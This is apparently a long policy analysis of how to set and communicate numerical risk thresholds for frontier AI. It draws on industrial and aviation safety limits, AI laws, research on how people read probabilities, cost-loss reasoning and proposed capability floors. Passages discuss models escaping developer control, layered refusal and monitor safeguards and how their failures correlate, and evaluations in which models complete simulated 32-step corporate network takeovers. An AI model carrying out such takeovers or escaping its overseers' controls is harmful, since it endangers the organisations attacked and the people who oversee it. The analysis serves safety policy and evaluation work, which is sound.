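For some evacuation equipment, the FAA asks for particular design features or reliability tests instead of probabilities, because so many different events can lead to an evacuation that it considers the probabilities impossible to determine. For complex systems that depend on software, it adds checks on how engineers wrote the requirements, built the system and corrected mistakes. Its list of outside events that manufacturers must consider includes lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage.

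### What AI laws specify

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a leading-edge model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

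HSE and California both use a cut-off of 50 people. HSE combines it with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, while California's law describes the chance only as "material". Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law does not set those thresholds, so one company could treat a yearly chance of 1 in 100 as material and another could use 1 in 10,000.

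New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. This would have limited the risk itself, but a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Later amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

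The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but sets no number for either. It defines a "systemic" risk as one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread widely. The effect may be on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is much broader than the American ones, since a risk can qualify without anyone dying.

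The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, requires them to set measurable levels of systemic risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and explain why they consider a given level acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. If the risk is not acceptable, they must not go ahead. The code does not specify the size of the margin. A developer that considers a score of 60% on a weapons test dangerous might stop at 50%, but the ten-point margin would protect people only if it covered the likely error in the test.

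| Rule | Does it fix severity? | Does it fix probability? |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's criterion for industrial sites | Yes, 50 or more deaths | Yes, 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Aviation rule for failure conditions | Yes, two or more deaths | Yes, about 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| SB 53 | Yes, by deaths, injuries and dollars | No, the risk must be "material" |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Yes, by deaths, injuries and dollars | No, the risk must not be "unreasonable" |
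| EU AI Act | Only in general terms | No |
| EU code of practice | Developers set their own criteria | Developers set their own criteria |

As Jackson and colleagues point out, SB 53 and the AI Act also leave assessment methods largely undefined. Two developers with equally dangerous models could therefore choose different methods as well as different limits. Regulators need their own expertise to challenge those choices. The European Commission has hired METR, the testing company EquiStamp and the research group Epoch AI to build tools for judging the risk that people lose control of a model, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*.

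### The UK's National Risk Register

The British government assigns numerical probabilities to disasters in its National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies it plans for. For each emergency, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario and put its likelihood in one of five bands. In the 2025 edition, the bands range from below 0.2% to above 25%. The likelihood covers a five-year period for accidents and natural hazards, and a two-year period for deliberate attacks.

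These bands don't separate very rare events, since a 1 in 600 chance and a 1 in a billion chance both fall in the lowest band. Even a chemical site at HSE's limit for 50 deaths, which has a 0.1% chance of such an accident over five years, falls in that band. The bands are reasonable for emergency planners, who need to know which disasters to prepare for, but they would not help an official decide whether a particular AI model was safe enough to release.

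The 2023 edition listed AI as a chronic risk, a long-running problem rather than a sudden emergency, and gave it no likelihood score. The 2025 edition covers acute emergencies, and the government analyses chronic risks, including AI, separately. An AI-assisted biological attack would still be an acute emergency, but the register gives no probability for AI's contribution to one.

### Should AI meet the nuclear or aviation standard?

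The first argument for applying the same standard is about consent. HSE's limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, and people who might die in an AI-enabled epidemic are in the public's position, because they did not choose the risk and many may never use the product. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, said on a podcast that she would expect people to agree that "it's not worth imposing whole number percentage risks" of destroying civilisation to get AI's benefits sooner. A yearly risk of 1% would be a hundred times HSE's limit for each member of the public.

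HSE's planning advice supports setting a strict limit before a product is in use. The agency usually advises against significant new housing near a hazardous plant if a resident's risk of death would be above 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of its general limit for the public. It reasons that refusing permission costs much less than making an existing site safer. Refusing to allow an AI model's release probably also costs much less than making the model safer afterwards, particularly if the developer plans to publish its weights.

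But the forecasts described earlier cannot show whether AI meets such a standard. The table compares HSE's limits for the public with four estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, each spread evenly over 78 years.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance by 2100 | Chance per year | HSE region |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | 1 in 2,600 | Unacceptable |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 | Tolerable, if as low as reasonably practicable |
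| Public, in percentages | 2% | 1 in 3,900 | Unacceptable |
| Public, as "1 in X" | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 2.3 billion | Broadly acceptable |

A regulator who relied on the public's estimates could ban AI or ignore it, depending on how the survey had phrased the question.

The result can also depend on which limit the regulator uses. Experts gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Assuming exactly 100,000 deaths in a world of eight billion people, each person's risk would be about 1 in 27 million, well inside HSE's broadly acceptable region. But the 0.3% chance is 30,000 times the limit on the extended F-N line. The forecast includes attacks without AI and covers the whole world, whereas HSE wrote its criterion for one industrial site, so this comparison doesn't show that AI companies are breaking a reasonable limit.

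Some obstacles would remain even with better forecasting. Nuclear and aviation engineers can list most of the ways their systems fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose model. Aviation's number also leaves out sabotage, while deliberate attack is the main concern with AI-enabled weapons. Unlike a bird that hits an engine, an attacker looks for weak points and will try another prompt if one fails.

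Under the FAA's rule, a developer would also have to show that two safeguards fail independently before taking credit for both. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, then add a second model to catch any that get through. If each misses 1 in 1,000 harmful requests and their failures are independent, both will miss about 1 in a million. If a tenth of the requests that get past the first model also get past the second, both will miss 1 in 10,000. Independence would be difficult to show if the two models shared training data or a design.

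A company that cannot show that its product meets the standard arguably should not sell it. HSE has precedents for this, such as 2-naphthylamine, a carcinogen that British law has banned since 1967 because nobody could find controls they trusted. The United States, by contrast, licensed nuclear reactors for years before anyone could calculate their overall risk. But those reactors had physical containment, and engineers could estimate an upper limit on the consequences of an accident. A developer cannot make a similar estimate for a model that strangers will use for purposes nobody has listed.

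HSE has warned against applying one industry's numbers to another, noting in its earlier work on nuclear risk that hazards differ between industries and that people may accept some more readily than others. Researchers have proposed numerical thresholds for AI, but if a law adopted 1 in a billion today, compliance would depend mostly on how willing a company was to defend an optimistic estimate. The engineering rules behind the number would be easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether one failure is enough to cause a disaster, or whether a developer has left out a precaution its competitors take, without first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe.

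## What do people understand when they are told of a small chance?

A regulator can hold a factory to a risk limit of 1 in 5,000 a year because the engineers on both sides are used to such figures. Most people who read a warning about an AI model are not used to them, and may infer a chance far from the one its writers meant. Psychologists have studied this gap for decades, mainly with statements about illness, climate change and foreign affairs. Most of their experiments use chances of 1 in 100 or more, so they are better evidence of how readers misinterpret chances than of how large the error would be for a very rare catastrophe.

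### Putting a number on "unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, uses "unlikely" for a chance below 33% and "likely" for one above 66%. Budescu and colleagues asked people what these words meant in sentences from its reports. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average best estimates were only ten points apart, at 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely".

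The IPCC's definitions may have caused some of the confusion, because they overlap (anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely"). Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the definitions that American intelligence agencies use, which do not overlap and put "very unlikely" at 5–20%. Their 924 participants, about half of them in Australia, read eight sentences from intelligence reports. For each sentence, they gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writer meant.

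The researchers then compared each reader's range with the official one by dividing the overlap between the two ranges by the total span they covered. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the overlap is 10 percentage points (5 to 15) and the total span is 19 (1 to 20), so the reader scores 53%.

| Where readers could find the official range | Average overlap with it | Best estimates that fell inside it |
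|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table, behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up, by pointing at the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets beside the word | 66% | 82% |

Printing the range beside the word doubled the overlap. Precise answers get low overlap scores (8–12% for "very unlikely" would score only 27%), but the share of best estimates inside the range rose too. Even so, 18% of best estimates fell outside it. The link to the table helped little because people seldom used it. Only 47% of those who had it ever opened the table, and they did so for about two sentences in eight. Overall, people with the link opened the table at about one in eight opportunities, the same rate Budescu and colleagues found in one of their climate studies.

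Readers disagreed most about the words for small chances. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". When participants saw the phrases on their own, they also put "almost no chance" higher than the official definition does. This makes it hard to describe the chance of a catastrophe in words, because ordinary phrases go no lower than a few per cent and the chances in dispute are often much smaller. If a developer writes "very unlikely" and means 1 in 10,000, a reader who assumes the lowest official figure, 5%, will overestimate the chance 500-fold. Anthropic's "very low" has no published range, so its readers are in the same position as the participants in the top row of the table.

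Companies may fear that readers will mistake a numerical estimate for a measurement. Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit had the same worry when their colleague Alan Barnes asked them to write phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)" in a trial that ran from 2004 to 2011. According to Barnes's account, described by Wintle and colleagues, the analysts got used to the numbers and paid closer attention to their own judgements.

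### Calling something possible

"Very unlikely" gives some idea of how small a risk is. Health organisations use "there is a chance" for risks that are just as small, but that phrase gives no idea of their size. *There is a very remote chance of inciting fear* (LaCour, 2021) gave people a hypothetical decision and described the risk in one of seven ways. Those who read phrases like "there is a chance" made choices that implied a higher probability than did those who read phrases like "very rarely".

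LaCour, Serra and colleagues (2023) followed this up in *Getting Lost In The "Realm Of Possibility"*, testing wording from real risk warnings with 3,207 participants. Participants perceived substantially more risk from phrases that presented an event only as possible than from the other formats. They also perceived more risk from verbal phrases in general than from numerical ones.

One explanation is that phrases such as "a chance" and "a possibility" make people think about the outcome happening, while "a doubt" makes them think about it not happening. Teigen (2025) calls this property "directionality". It can have a large effect on decisions. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would work as when its success was "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had given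 the two phrases the same probability.

"Cannot rule out" also affirms a possibility without giving its probability. A developer uses it to report a gap in the evidence, but many readers will probably take it as a forecast that the probability is fairly high. Juanchich and Sirota report in *How much will the sea level rise?* that people put "possible" at between 35% and 60% on average. Readers may also go straight from capability to harm, although a model can have a dangerous capability without anyone using it to kill people.

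Stronger wording may not help. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that over 5,000 people took an online quiz and disagreed more about "realistic possibility" than about any other phrase. British officials define that phrase as a 40–50% chance. The quiz's 19 phrases, described in Kucharski's *CAPphrase*, also include "could happen" and "might happen", and participants split almost evenly over which was likelier. Participants chose to take the quiz, so they may not represent the public, but most probably cared more than average about what such phrases mean.

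Speakers add to the confusion by choosing extreme outcomes. Juanchich and Sirota describe experiments in which people saw how long a sample of computer batteries had lasted and then completed a sentence about them. People tended to use "possible" for a duration that only about 10% of the batteries had reached, although listeners take "possible" to mean a chance of about 50%. They used "unlikely" for durations that no battery had reached, and then estimated the chance at 20%. In four experiments of their own on sea-level rise, Juanchich and Sirota found that 59% of predictions in words named an extreme outcome. A developer's staff could easily do the same if asked what a new model might possibly do.

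### "1 in 13" or "7 in 91"

Numbers avoid some of these problems, but readers also react to the form of a number. *"1-in-X" bias* (Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon, 2018) reports five experiments in which 975 American online workers imagined booking a trip and then learning of a risk of disease. Some read that the chance of catching malaria in Kenya was "1 in 13", and others that it was "7 in 91". People judged the first chance to be higher, although the two are equal.

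The size of the effect depended on how people answered. On a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", the average rating for "1 in X" was 0.63 standard deviations higher than for the larger numbers. If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical reader of "1 in X" gave a higher rating than about 74% of the people who read the other form. On numerical scales, the gap was only 0.19 standard deviations. Participants overestimated the true chance by an average of 6.0 percentage points with "1 in X" and 3.5 points with the larger numbers. They were also slightly more willing to cancel the trip after reading "1 in X". People who were good with numbers made smaller errors, but the change of form affected them about as much as it affected everyone else.

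These risks ran from about 1% to 33%, and the percentage scale moved in steps of one point, so participants could not enter 1 in 10,000. There is some evidence about rarer events. *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices* (Pighin, Bogani and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of travel during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which people were less willing to visit a country where "1 in 3,811" people were infected than one where "26 out of 100,000" were.

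Pighin and colleagues tested the effect with real money and 1,039 participants. Each received £1 and could either give up a small part of it for certain or risk it all in a lottery. When the certain loss was 5 pence, the same as the lottery's expected loss, fewer people took the lottery if the chance of losing was stated as "1 in 20" than if it was stated as "5 in 100". The effect remained when the certain loss rose to 6 pence, which made the lottery the better choice on average, but disappeared at 7 pence. The bias can therefore change a decision between options of similar value, but a moderate difference in value was enough to overcome it.

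The effect can reverse when people compare two ratios. Pighin and colleagues describe experiments in which people could win by drawing a red jelly bean from a tray. More of them chose a tray with 30 red beans in 100 than one with 3 in 10, presumably because they paid more attention to the number of red beans than to the size of the tray. Someone who reads only one company's report might therefore be more alarmed by "1 in 1,000" than they would have been by "10 in 10,000", while an official comparing two companies' reports might find "10 in 10,000" more alarming.

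LaCour and colleagues found that stating a chance as "1 in X" did not always raise perceived risk compared with stating it as a percentage. Within the "1 in X" format, perceived risk fell as the true chance rose, perhaps because some readers react to the size of X and see 1 in 10,000 as a bigger danger than 1 in 100. The format also affects the estimates people give. The public's estimates of AI extinction risk were far lower when people had to answer as "1 in X", although the survey also changed the reference events. No format is free of error, but using the same denominator throughout a document at least lets readers compare the numerators.

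### When the chance is very small

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told people the yearly chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. Participants barely distinguished between a plant with a chance of 1 in 100,000 and one with a chance of 1 in 10 million, so a company that made its plant a hundred times safer might get no credit for it. If the accident would kill 5,000 people, the expected deaths per year are 0.05 at the first plant and 0.0005 at the second. Participants could tell the plants apart when they had fairly detailed comparisons with other risks, such as car accidents, at several points on the probability scale.

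People may treat very small chances alike because they react mainly to whether an event is possible. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky offered people a hypothetical choice between losing 5 Israeli pounds for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The expected losses are equal, but 83% preferred the certain loss. People usually gamble to avoid a certain loss, so this choice suggests that they gave the small chance too much weight.

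People tend to do the opposite when they learn the chances from experience. They usually choose as if a rare outcome were less likely than it is, as *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports, although they neglect it less if the outcome is also extreme. One reason is that small samples often contain no rare events at all. If 1 conversation in 1,000 with a model goes badly wrong, a person who has had 500 conversations has a 61% chance of never having seen it happen:

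0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

This may explain some of the disagreement between people who work with AI every day and people who only read about its dangers. An engineer who has used AI for months without incident and a newspaper reader who has just seen the words "biological weapon" could react very differently to the same 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. The engineer can learn about common faults from that experience, but almost nothing about a catastrophe that unlikely.

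### Ranges, trust and choices

Officials sometimes leave out a range because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on how stating uncertainty affects trust. The experiments involved 5,780 people in total, included one on the BBC News website, and used figures on subjects such as unemployment. A numerical range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, and by less than a vaguer warning that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

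This favours a numerical range such as "between 20 and 200 in 100,000" over wording like Anthropic's February label for novel weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". But the experiments dealt with facts about the present and used fairly narrow ranges, whereas the middle half of the forecasts for a severe outbreak in 2028 spanned a factor of 200. A reader could reasonably conclude from such a wide range that nobody knows the answer. Any resulting loss of trust would be partly justified, and hiding the range would only delay it.

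People can make poor decisions even when they have exact figures. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants (2,072 across all the experiments) to divide a budget of $100 million among projects against three threats to human survival. Participants saw the chance of each disaster and how much the money would reduce it, and had to minimise the chance that any of the three happened.

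Participants rightly gave more money to projects where it would do more good, but they spread it too evenly and gave too little to the most likely disasters. On a measure of evenness where three equal shares score 1.10, participants' allocations in the first experiment averaged 1.03, while the best allocations averaged 0.83.

Participants' neglect of the likelier disasters matters because humanity has to survive all three, so the chances of survival multiply. Suppose the chances of surviving two disasters are 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both, while raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%. With small risks, this effect almost disappears. If the chances of survival are 99% and 99.9%, reducing either risk by a tenth of a percentage point has nearly the same value. A government dealing with small risks mainly needs to know how much each measure would reduce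 them, which was the information participants used best.

### Reassurance at L'Aquila

In early 2009, months of small earthquakes frightened the people of L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. The national commission on major risks met there on 31 March. According to the minutes, one of its seismologists thought a repeat of the city's disastrous 1703 earthquake was unlikely in the short term, but said nobody could rule it out completely.

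Residents heard a much more comforting message. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, said scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. De Bernardinis agreed when the interviewer suggested that people relax with a glass of wine. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake struck at night and killed more than 300 people. Relatives said some of the dead would normally have gone outside after that evening's strong tremors but stayed in bed because of the reassurance.

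The science behind it was also wrong, because a series of small earthquakes slightly raises the short-term chance of a large one. In 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeal court acquitted the scientists two years later and gave De Bernardinis a reduced, suspended sentence, which Italy's highest court confirmed in 2015.

The commission's wording would not have helped residents much either. They could have taken "unlikely" to mean anything from almost zero to 44%, and "cannot exclude" would have alarmed some people without telling them what to do. Officials could have said that the chance of a large earthquake that week was higher than usual but still small, and that people in old stone buildings should sleep elsewhere after any strong tremor. A family could have followed that advice without understanding the probability. Nobody can know how many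 would have done so, but the advice was easy to follow, and many local people already had the habit.

### A vague sentence, rewritten

Suppose a developer publishes this about an imaginary model:

> We cannot rule out that Model K could help with biological weapons, but we consider the risk very low.

With invented estimates and test results, a more useful version might read:

> We estimate a chance of between 20 and 200 in 100,000 that, in the year after its release, Model K will enable a biological attack that kills at least 50 people and would have failed without it. The range covers the middle half of the estimates from twelve outside specialists. Model K matched experts on a written virology test, but we have not yet tested whether it helps beginners in a laboratory. For comparison, about 8 in 100,000 British workers in farming, forestry and fishing died at work in 1999/2000, and about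 1,000 in 100,000 people die of all causes in an average year. Until we have laboratory results, only vetted customers will get detailed help with virology. Without that restriction, we would expect the chance to be about twice as high. If the laboratory trial shows that Model K doubles beginners' success rate, we will keep the restriction and publish a new estimate within a month.

The evidence for some of these changes is stronger than for others.

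| Change | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Event: an attack that kills "50 people or more" | Listeners misjudge predictions of extreme outcomes, and Juanchich and Sirota advise forecasters to state whether a figure is a minimum or a maximum. |
| Period: the year after release | This comes from arithmetic, since a 1% chance each year becomes 9.6% over ten years. |
| Range: numbers in place of "very low" | Wintle and colleagues found that overlap with the intended meaning doubled when the range stood beside the word. In the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, ranges cost little trust. |
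| The same denominator throughout | Sirota and colleagues found that equal ratios seemed different when their numerators differed. |
| Basis: test results in place of "cannot rule out" | LaCour and colleagues found that "realm of possibility" phrases substantially raised perceived risk. |
| Comparison: one familiar risk below the range and one above it | Kunreuther and colleagues found that people needed comparisons to distinguish very small chances. |
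| Planned response, with its effect on the risk | Participants in the experiments by Elga and colleagues made good use of information about how far a measure would reduce a risk. L'Aquila also suggests that people need to know what to do. |

The comparisons need the most care. They show how likely the attack is but not how severe it would be, since a farm accident kills one person and the attack would kill at least 50. The statement gives a comparison on each side of the range because a developer could otherwise make almost any risk look small by choosing an alarming comparison.

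The new version is also more than eight times as long as the old one, and journalists will shorten it. If they keep only one sentence, it should be the first, which gives the event, the period and the range. Before publication, the developer could test the wording by asking readers what chance they think it describes and what they would do about it. This need not be expensive, since Sirota and colleagues paid each of their online participants a dollar.

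## Where should the thresholds for escalation sit?

Even if a developer states its estimate clearly, somebody must decide how large the chance has to be before it calls for action. Weather forecasters have a simple method for this, called the cost-loss rule, which compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. A fruit grower, for example, can use it to decide whether a given chance of frost justifies paying to heat the orchard. For a catastrophe, the rule often justifies acting on a chance well below 1%.

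### The cost of acting and the loss averted

Suppose a disaster has a chance *p* of happening and would cost *L*, and that a precaution costing *C* would certainly prevent it. Someone who does nothing has an expected loss of *pL*, while someone who acts pays *C*. Acting is cheaper on average when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means

*p* > *C* / *L*

If a precaution costs $100 million and would prevent a loss of $100 billion, it is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above 0.1%. Most precautions prevent only part of a loss. If this one would only halve the loss, it would avert $50 billion, and the threshold would double to 0.2%.

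Each precaution has its own threshold. The table uses invented figures for a disaster that would cost $100 billion.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of the loss it prevents | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give detailed virology help only to vetted customers | $10 million | Half | 0.02% |
| Delay the release by three months | $1 billion | Half | 2% |
| Never release the model | $20 billion | Nine-tenths | 22% |

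A 1% chance of disaster would justify the first precaution but neither of the others. A company that has taken the first should also use a higher threshold for the other two, because less of the loss remains for them to prevent.

The threshold depends on who bears the loss. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $1 billion has no financial reason to count the other $99 billion of a $100 billion loss. For a precaution that costs $100 million, the company's threshold is therefore 10%, while society's is 0.1%. This is a strong reason for somebody other than the developer to set the threshold, or at least to check it. The rule treats a sure cost of $100 million and an expected loss of $100 million as equally bad, so a government that especially wants to avoid the largest disasters should act at a lower probability than the rule gives.

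### When most alarms are false

A developer usually acts on a test result, and tests make mistakes. Suppose 1 in 1,000 models of a certain kind is dangerous, and a test detects 90% of the dangerous ones but also raises an alarm for 5% of the safe ones. Among 100,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Alarm | Clear result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe models | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
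| All models | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,085 alarms, 90 are real, so a model that sets off an alarm has about a 1.8% chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous model would certainly cause a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss after an alarm is about $1.8 billion. A developer should therefore pay $100 million to prevent the disaster, even though the alarm is very likely false. Without an alarm, the chance of danger is about 1 in 9,500 and the expected loss is about $10.5 million, so the $100 million precaution is not worth paying for.

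There are about 55 false alarms for every real one. Acting on every alarm costs about $5.65 billion for each disaster prevented, which is still much less than the disaster would cost. A long run of false alarms therefore does not show that the threshold is too low. But if only 1 in 100,000 models were dangerous, a model that set off the same test would have only about a 1 in 5,600 chance of being dangerous, which is too low to justify the precaution.

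After an alarm, a developer may want to test again. If a second, independent test of the same quality also raises an alarm, the chance of danger rises to about 24%. If the second result is clear, the chance falls to 0.19%, which is still above the 0.1% threshold. On these figures, a developer would be wrong to drop its precautions after one clear retest. The second result is even weaker evidence if both tests have the same blind spots.

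The cost-loss rule can also show when a test is worth running. Suppose the test costs $1 million and the developer will take the $100 million precaution after any alarm. The average costs, in millions of dollars, are

- doing nothing: 100,000*p*
- testing, then following the result: 1 + 100 × (chance of an alarm) + 100,000 × 0.1*p*
- taking the precaution without a test: 100

The chance of an alarm is 0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*). Doing nothing has the lowest expected cost when *p* is below about 1 in 15,000, and testing does when *p* is between that and about 0.93%. Above 0.93%, the developer should act without waiting for a test, because the test would miss a tenth of dangerous models and a result without an alarm would not be reassuring enough to change the decision. The threshold for starting an investigation can therefore be much lower than the threshold for the precaution, which is 1 in 1,000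 when nobody can run a test.

This calculation leaves out how false alarms affect the people who respond to them. If staff learn to ignore half of the alarms, the precaution prevents only half as much of the loss.

### From a limit on risk to a limit on ability

The cost-loss rule needs a probability of harm, but AI developers mostly measure what their models can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way to connect the two. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI system's abilities to harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

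In the earlier example of a five-stage biological attack, the invented figures gave a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 without AI. Suppose a government allows AI to add at most another 1 in 20,000, doubling the total. A model that helps only with laboratory work can then raise the attacker's chance of producing the agent from 10% to at most 20% without exceeding that limit. The capability threshold is therefore 20%, and a developer could run a trial with harmless substitutes to see how close its model comes. If the trial might understate the model's help, the developer should add safeguards sooner, perhaps at 15%.

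The laboratory threshold is lower if the model also helps at another stage. If the model raises the chance of obtaining workable instructions from 20% to 30%, that uses up half of the permitted increase, and the laboratory threshold falls to about 13%. If it leads twice as many groups to make an attempt, the total has already doubled, so no help with laboratory work is allowed. A capability threshold therefore depends on assumptions about the model's other abilities and the number of attackers, and somebody has to revise it when these change.

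Koessler and her co-authors see several advantages in starting from risk. A company that chooses its limit before it sees the estimate can't so easily decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. The same limit can also apply to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas separate capability thresholds might accidentally allow far more risk in one area than in the other. They noted in 2024 that companies seemed to consider mostly whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict if, for example, few attackers can access the model.

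Their main objection to their own proposal is that risk estimates are unreliable. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. As a partial remedy, they suggest asking different assessors about different stages of an attack, so that no assessor can easily shift the overall estimate. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds without fully determining them, and that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Crossing a risk threshold could require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, without automatically stopping a release. This makes sense as long as the estimates are poor, since these steps do little damage if an estimate is wrong.

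The scope of a limit needs as much care as the number. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit that covers only 12 months would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A limit for one kind of attack must also be stricter than a limit for all attacks together. Aviation regulators, for example, divided their overall target among about 100 failure conditions.

### Proposed minimum thresholds

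In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn this approach into common minimum thresholds, or "floors", for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Any company could still choose stricter thresholds. For cyber and biological misuse, they calculate expected harm by multiplying the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI.

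**Cyberattacks.** For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10% more with it. If 60% of the extra 5,000 attempts succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is $12 billion a year. The total across ten kinds of attack depends heavily on who has access to the model. For a model like Claude Mythos Preview, it comes to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers.

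| Who can use the model | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

For comparison, the researchers use $1 billion a year, a figure taken from California's SB 53. To get below it, safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the $67.9 billion exposure that comes with public access. This is a useful way to express what a safeguard must achieve, but the amounts are very rough. The researchers guessed the effects of the different kinds of access and started from an estimate of worldwide cybercrime that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also left out AI's help to defenders. SB 53's $1 billion is for a single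 incident, while most of the $67.9 billion would come from many small crimes such as phishing.

Their proposed trigger is much simpler. Testers place a model in a simulated corporate network where a full takeover requires 32 steps, and the model crosses the floor if it ever completes all 32. No model released before 2026 did so. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all ten runs. GPT-5.5, released in April, succeeded in two of ten. Mythos Preview, also released in April, succeeded in three of ten runs according to a report that month, and in six of ten in a later evaluation. Each run has a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, because models get further with more tokens.

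A single lucky run can set off the trigger, although Anterola and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero as soon as the model succeeds once. For one success in ten runs, it is about 0.25%. Whether a model sets off the trigger therefore depends a lot on the number of runs. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of doing so in ten runs and a 92% chance in 50. Ten failures in ten runs are also weak reassurance, because they rule out only success rates above about 26% at 95% confidence.

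The trigger also has little connection to the estimate of harm. By the same calculation, a model that failed every run would still add $49.9 billion in harm a year, about 50 times the $1 billion reference figure, because most of the estimated harm comes from crimes that require much less skill. A threshold derived from expected harm would therefore be far lower. The researchers say the trigger does not rest on the dollar figures and that the change from no completed attacks to some is enough to justify it. That is a reasonable argument for extra scrutiny, but it means the capability threshold is no longer derived from a risk threshold.

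The strongest models had already crossed this floor by April 2026, so it cannot distinguish among models at that level or above. The proposal includes higher steps for finding software flaws without human help and for breaking into well-defended systems. According to its evidence, AI systems have already reached the first of these steps for open-source software, where one project reported 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws. Anterola and colleagues do not give these higher steps a trigger as precise as the floor.

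**Biological weapons.** They found too little evidence to set a floor for biology. Researchers can use breach reports and simulated networks to estimate how often cyberattacks succeed, but there are almost no sophisticated biological attacks to count. No existing test combines coverage of the whole path to an attack, validation by several organisations and room for higher scores. The best models score about 52% on a virology test where specialists average about 22%, but that test mainly measures skill at troubleshooting experiments.

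Anterola and colleagues instead describe what a future floor should look like. Experts would estimate a range for how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a computer would combine thousands of random draws from those ranges. The floor might apply if the model more than doubled the chance of a successful attack in at least a tenth of the draws. The help would have to come mainly at the hardest stages, which are getting materials, turning the agent into a usable weapon and releasing it. Advice that every strong model can already give would not count by itself.

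An advantage of this design is that the threshold becomes stricter when experts are less sure how much a model helps, because more of the draws will show a large increase. But doubling a chance of 1 in 1,000 adds a thousand times as much risk as doubling a chance of 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues advise against relative limits for this reason, observing that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. A biological floor would need a limit on the added chance as well as on the ratio.

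Attackers may also have several ways to complete a stage. If three independent ways of getting material each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%. A threshold based on a model with only one route would be too high.

**Automated research.** For AI that speeds up AI research, the proposal uses the pace of progress, since nobody can yet model the paths to harm. Anthropic's threshold refers to twice the normal rate of progress, judged over a year, and OpenAI's to about five times the rate in 2024, sustained for several months. If "several months" means three, both amount to a year of extra progress:

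(2 − 1) × 12 months = (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

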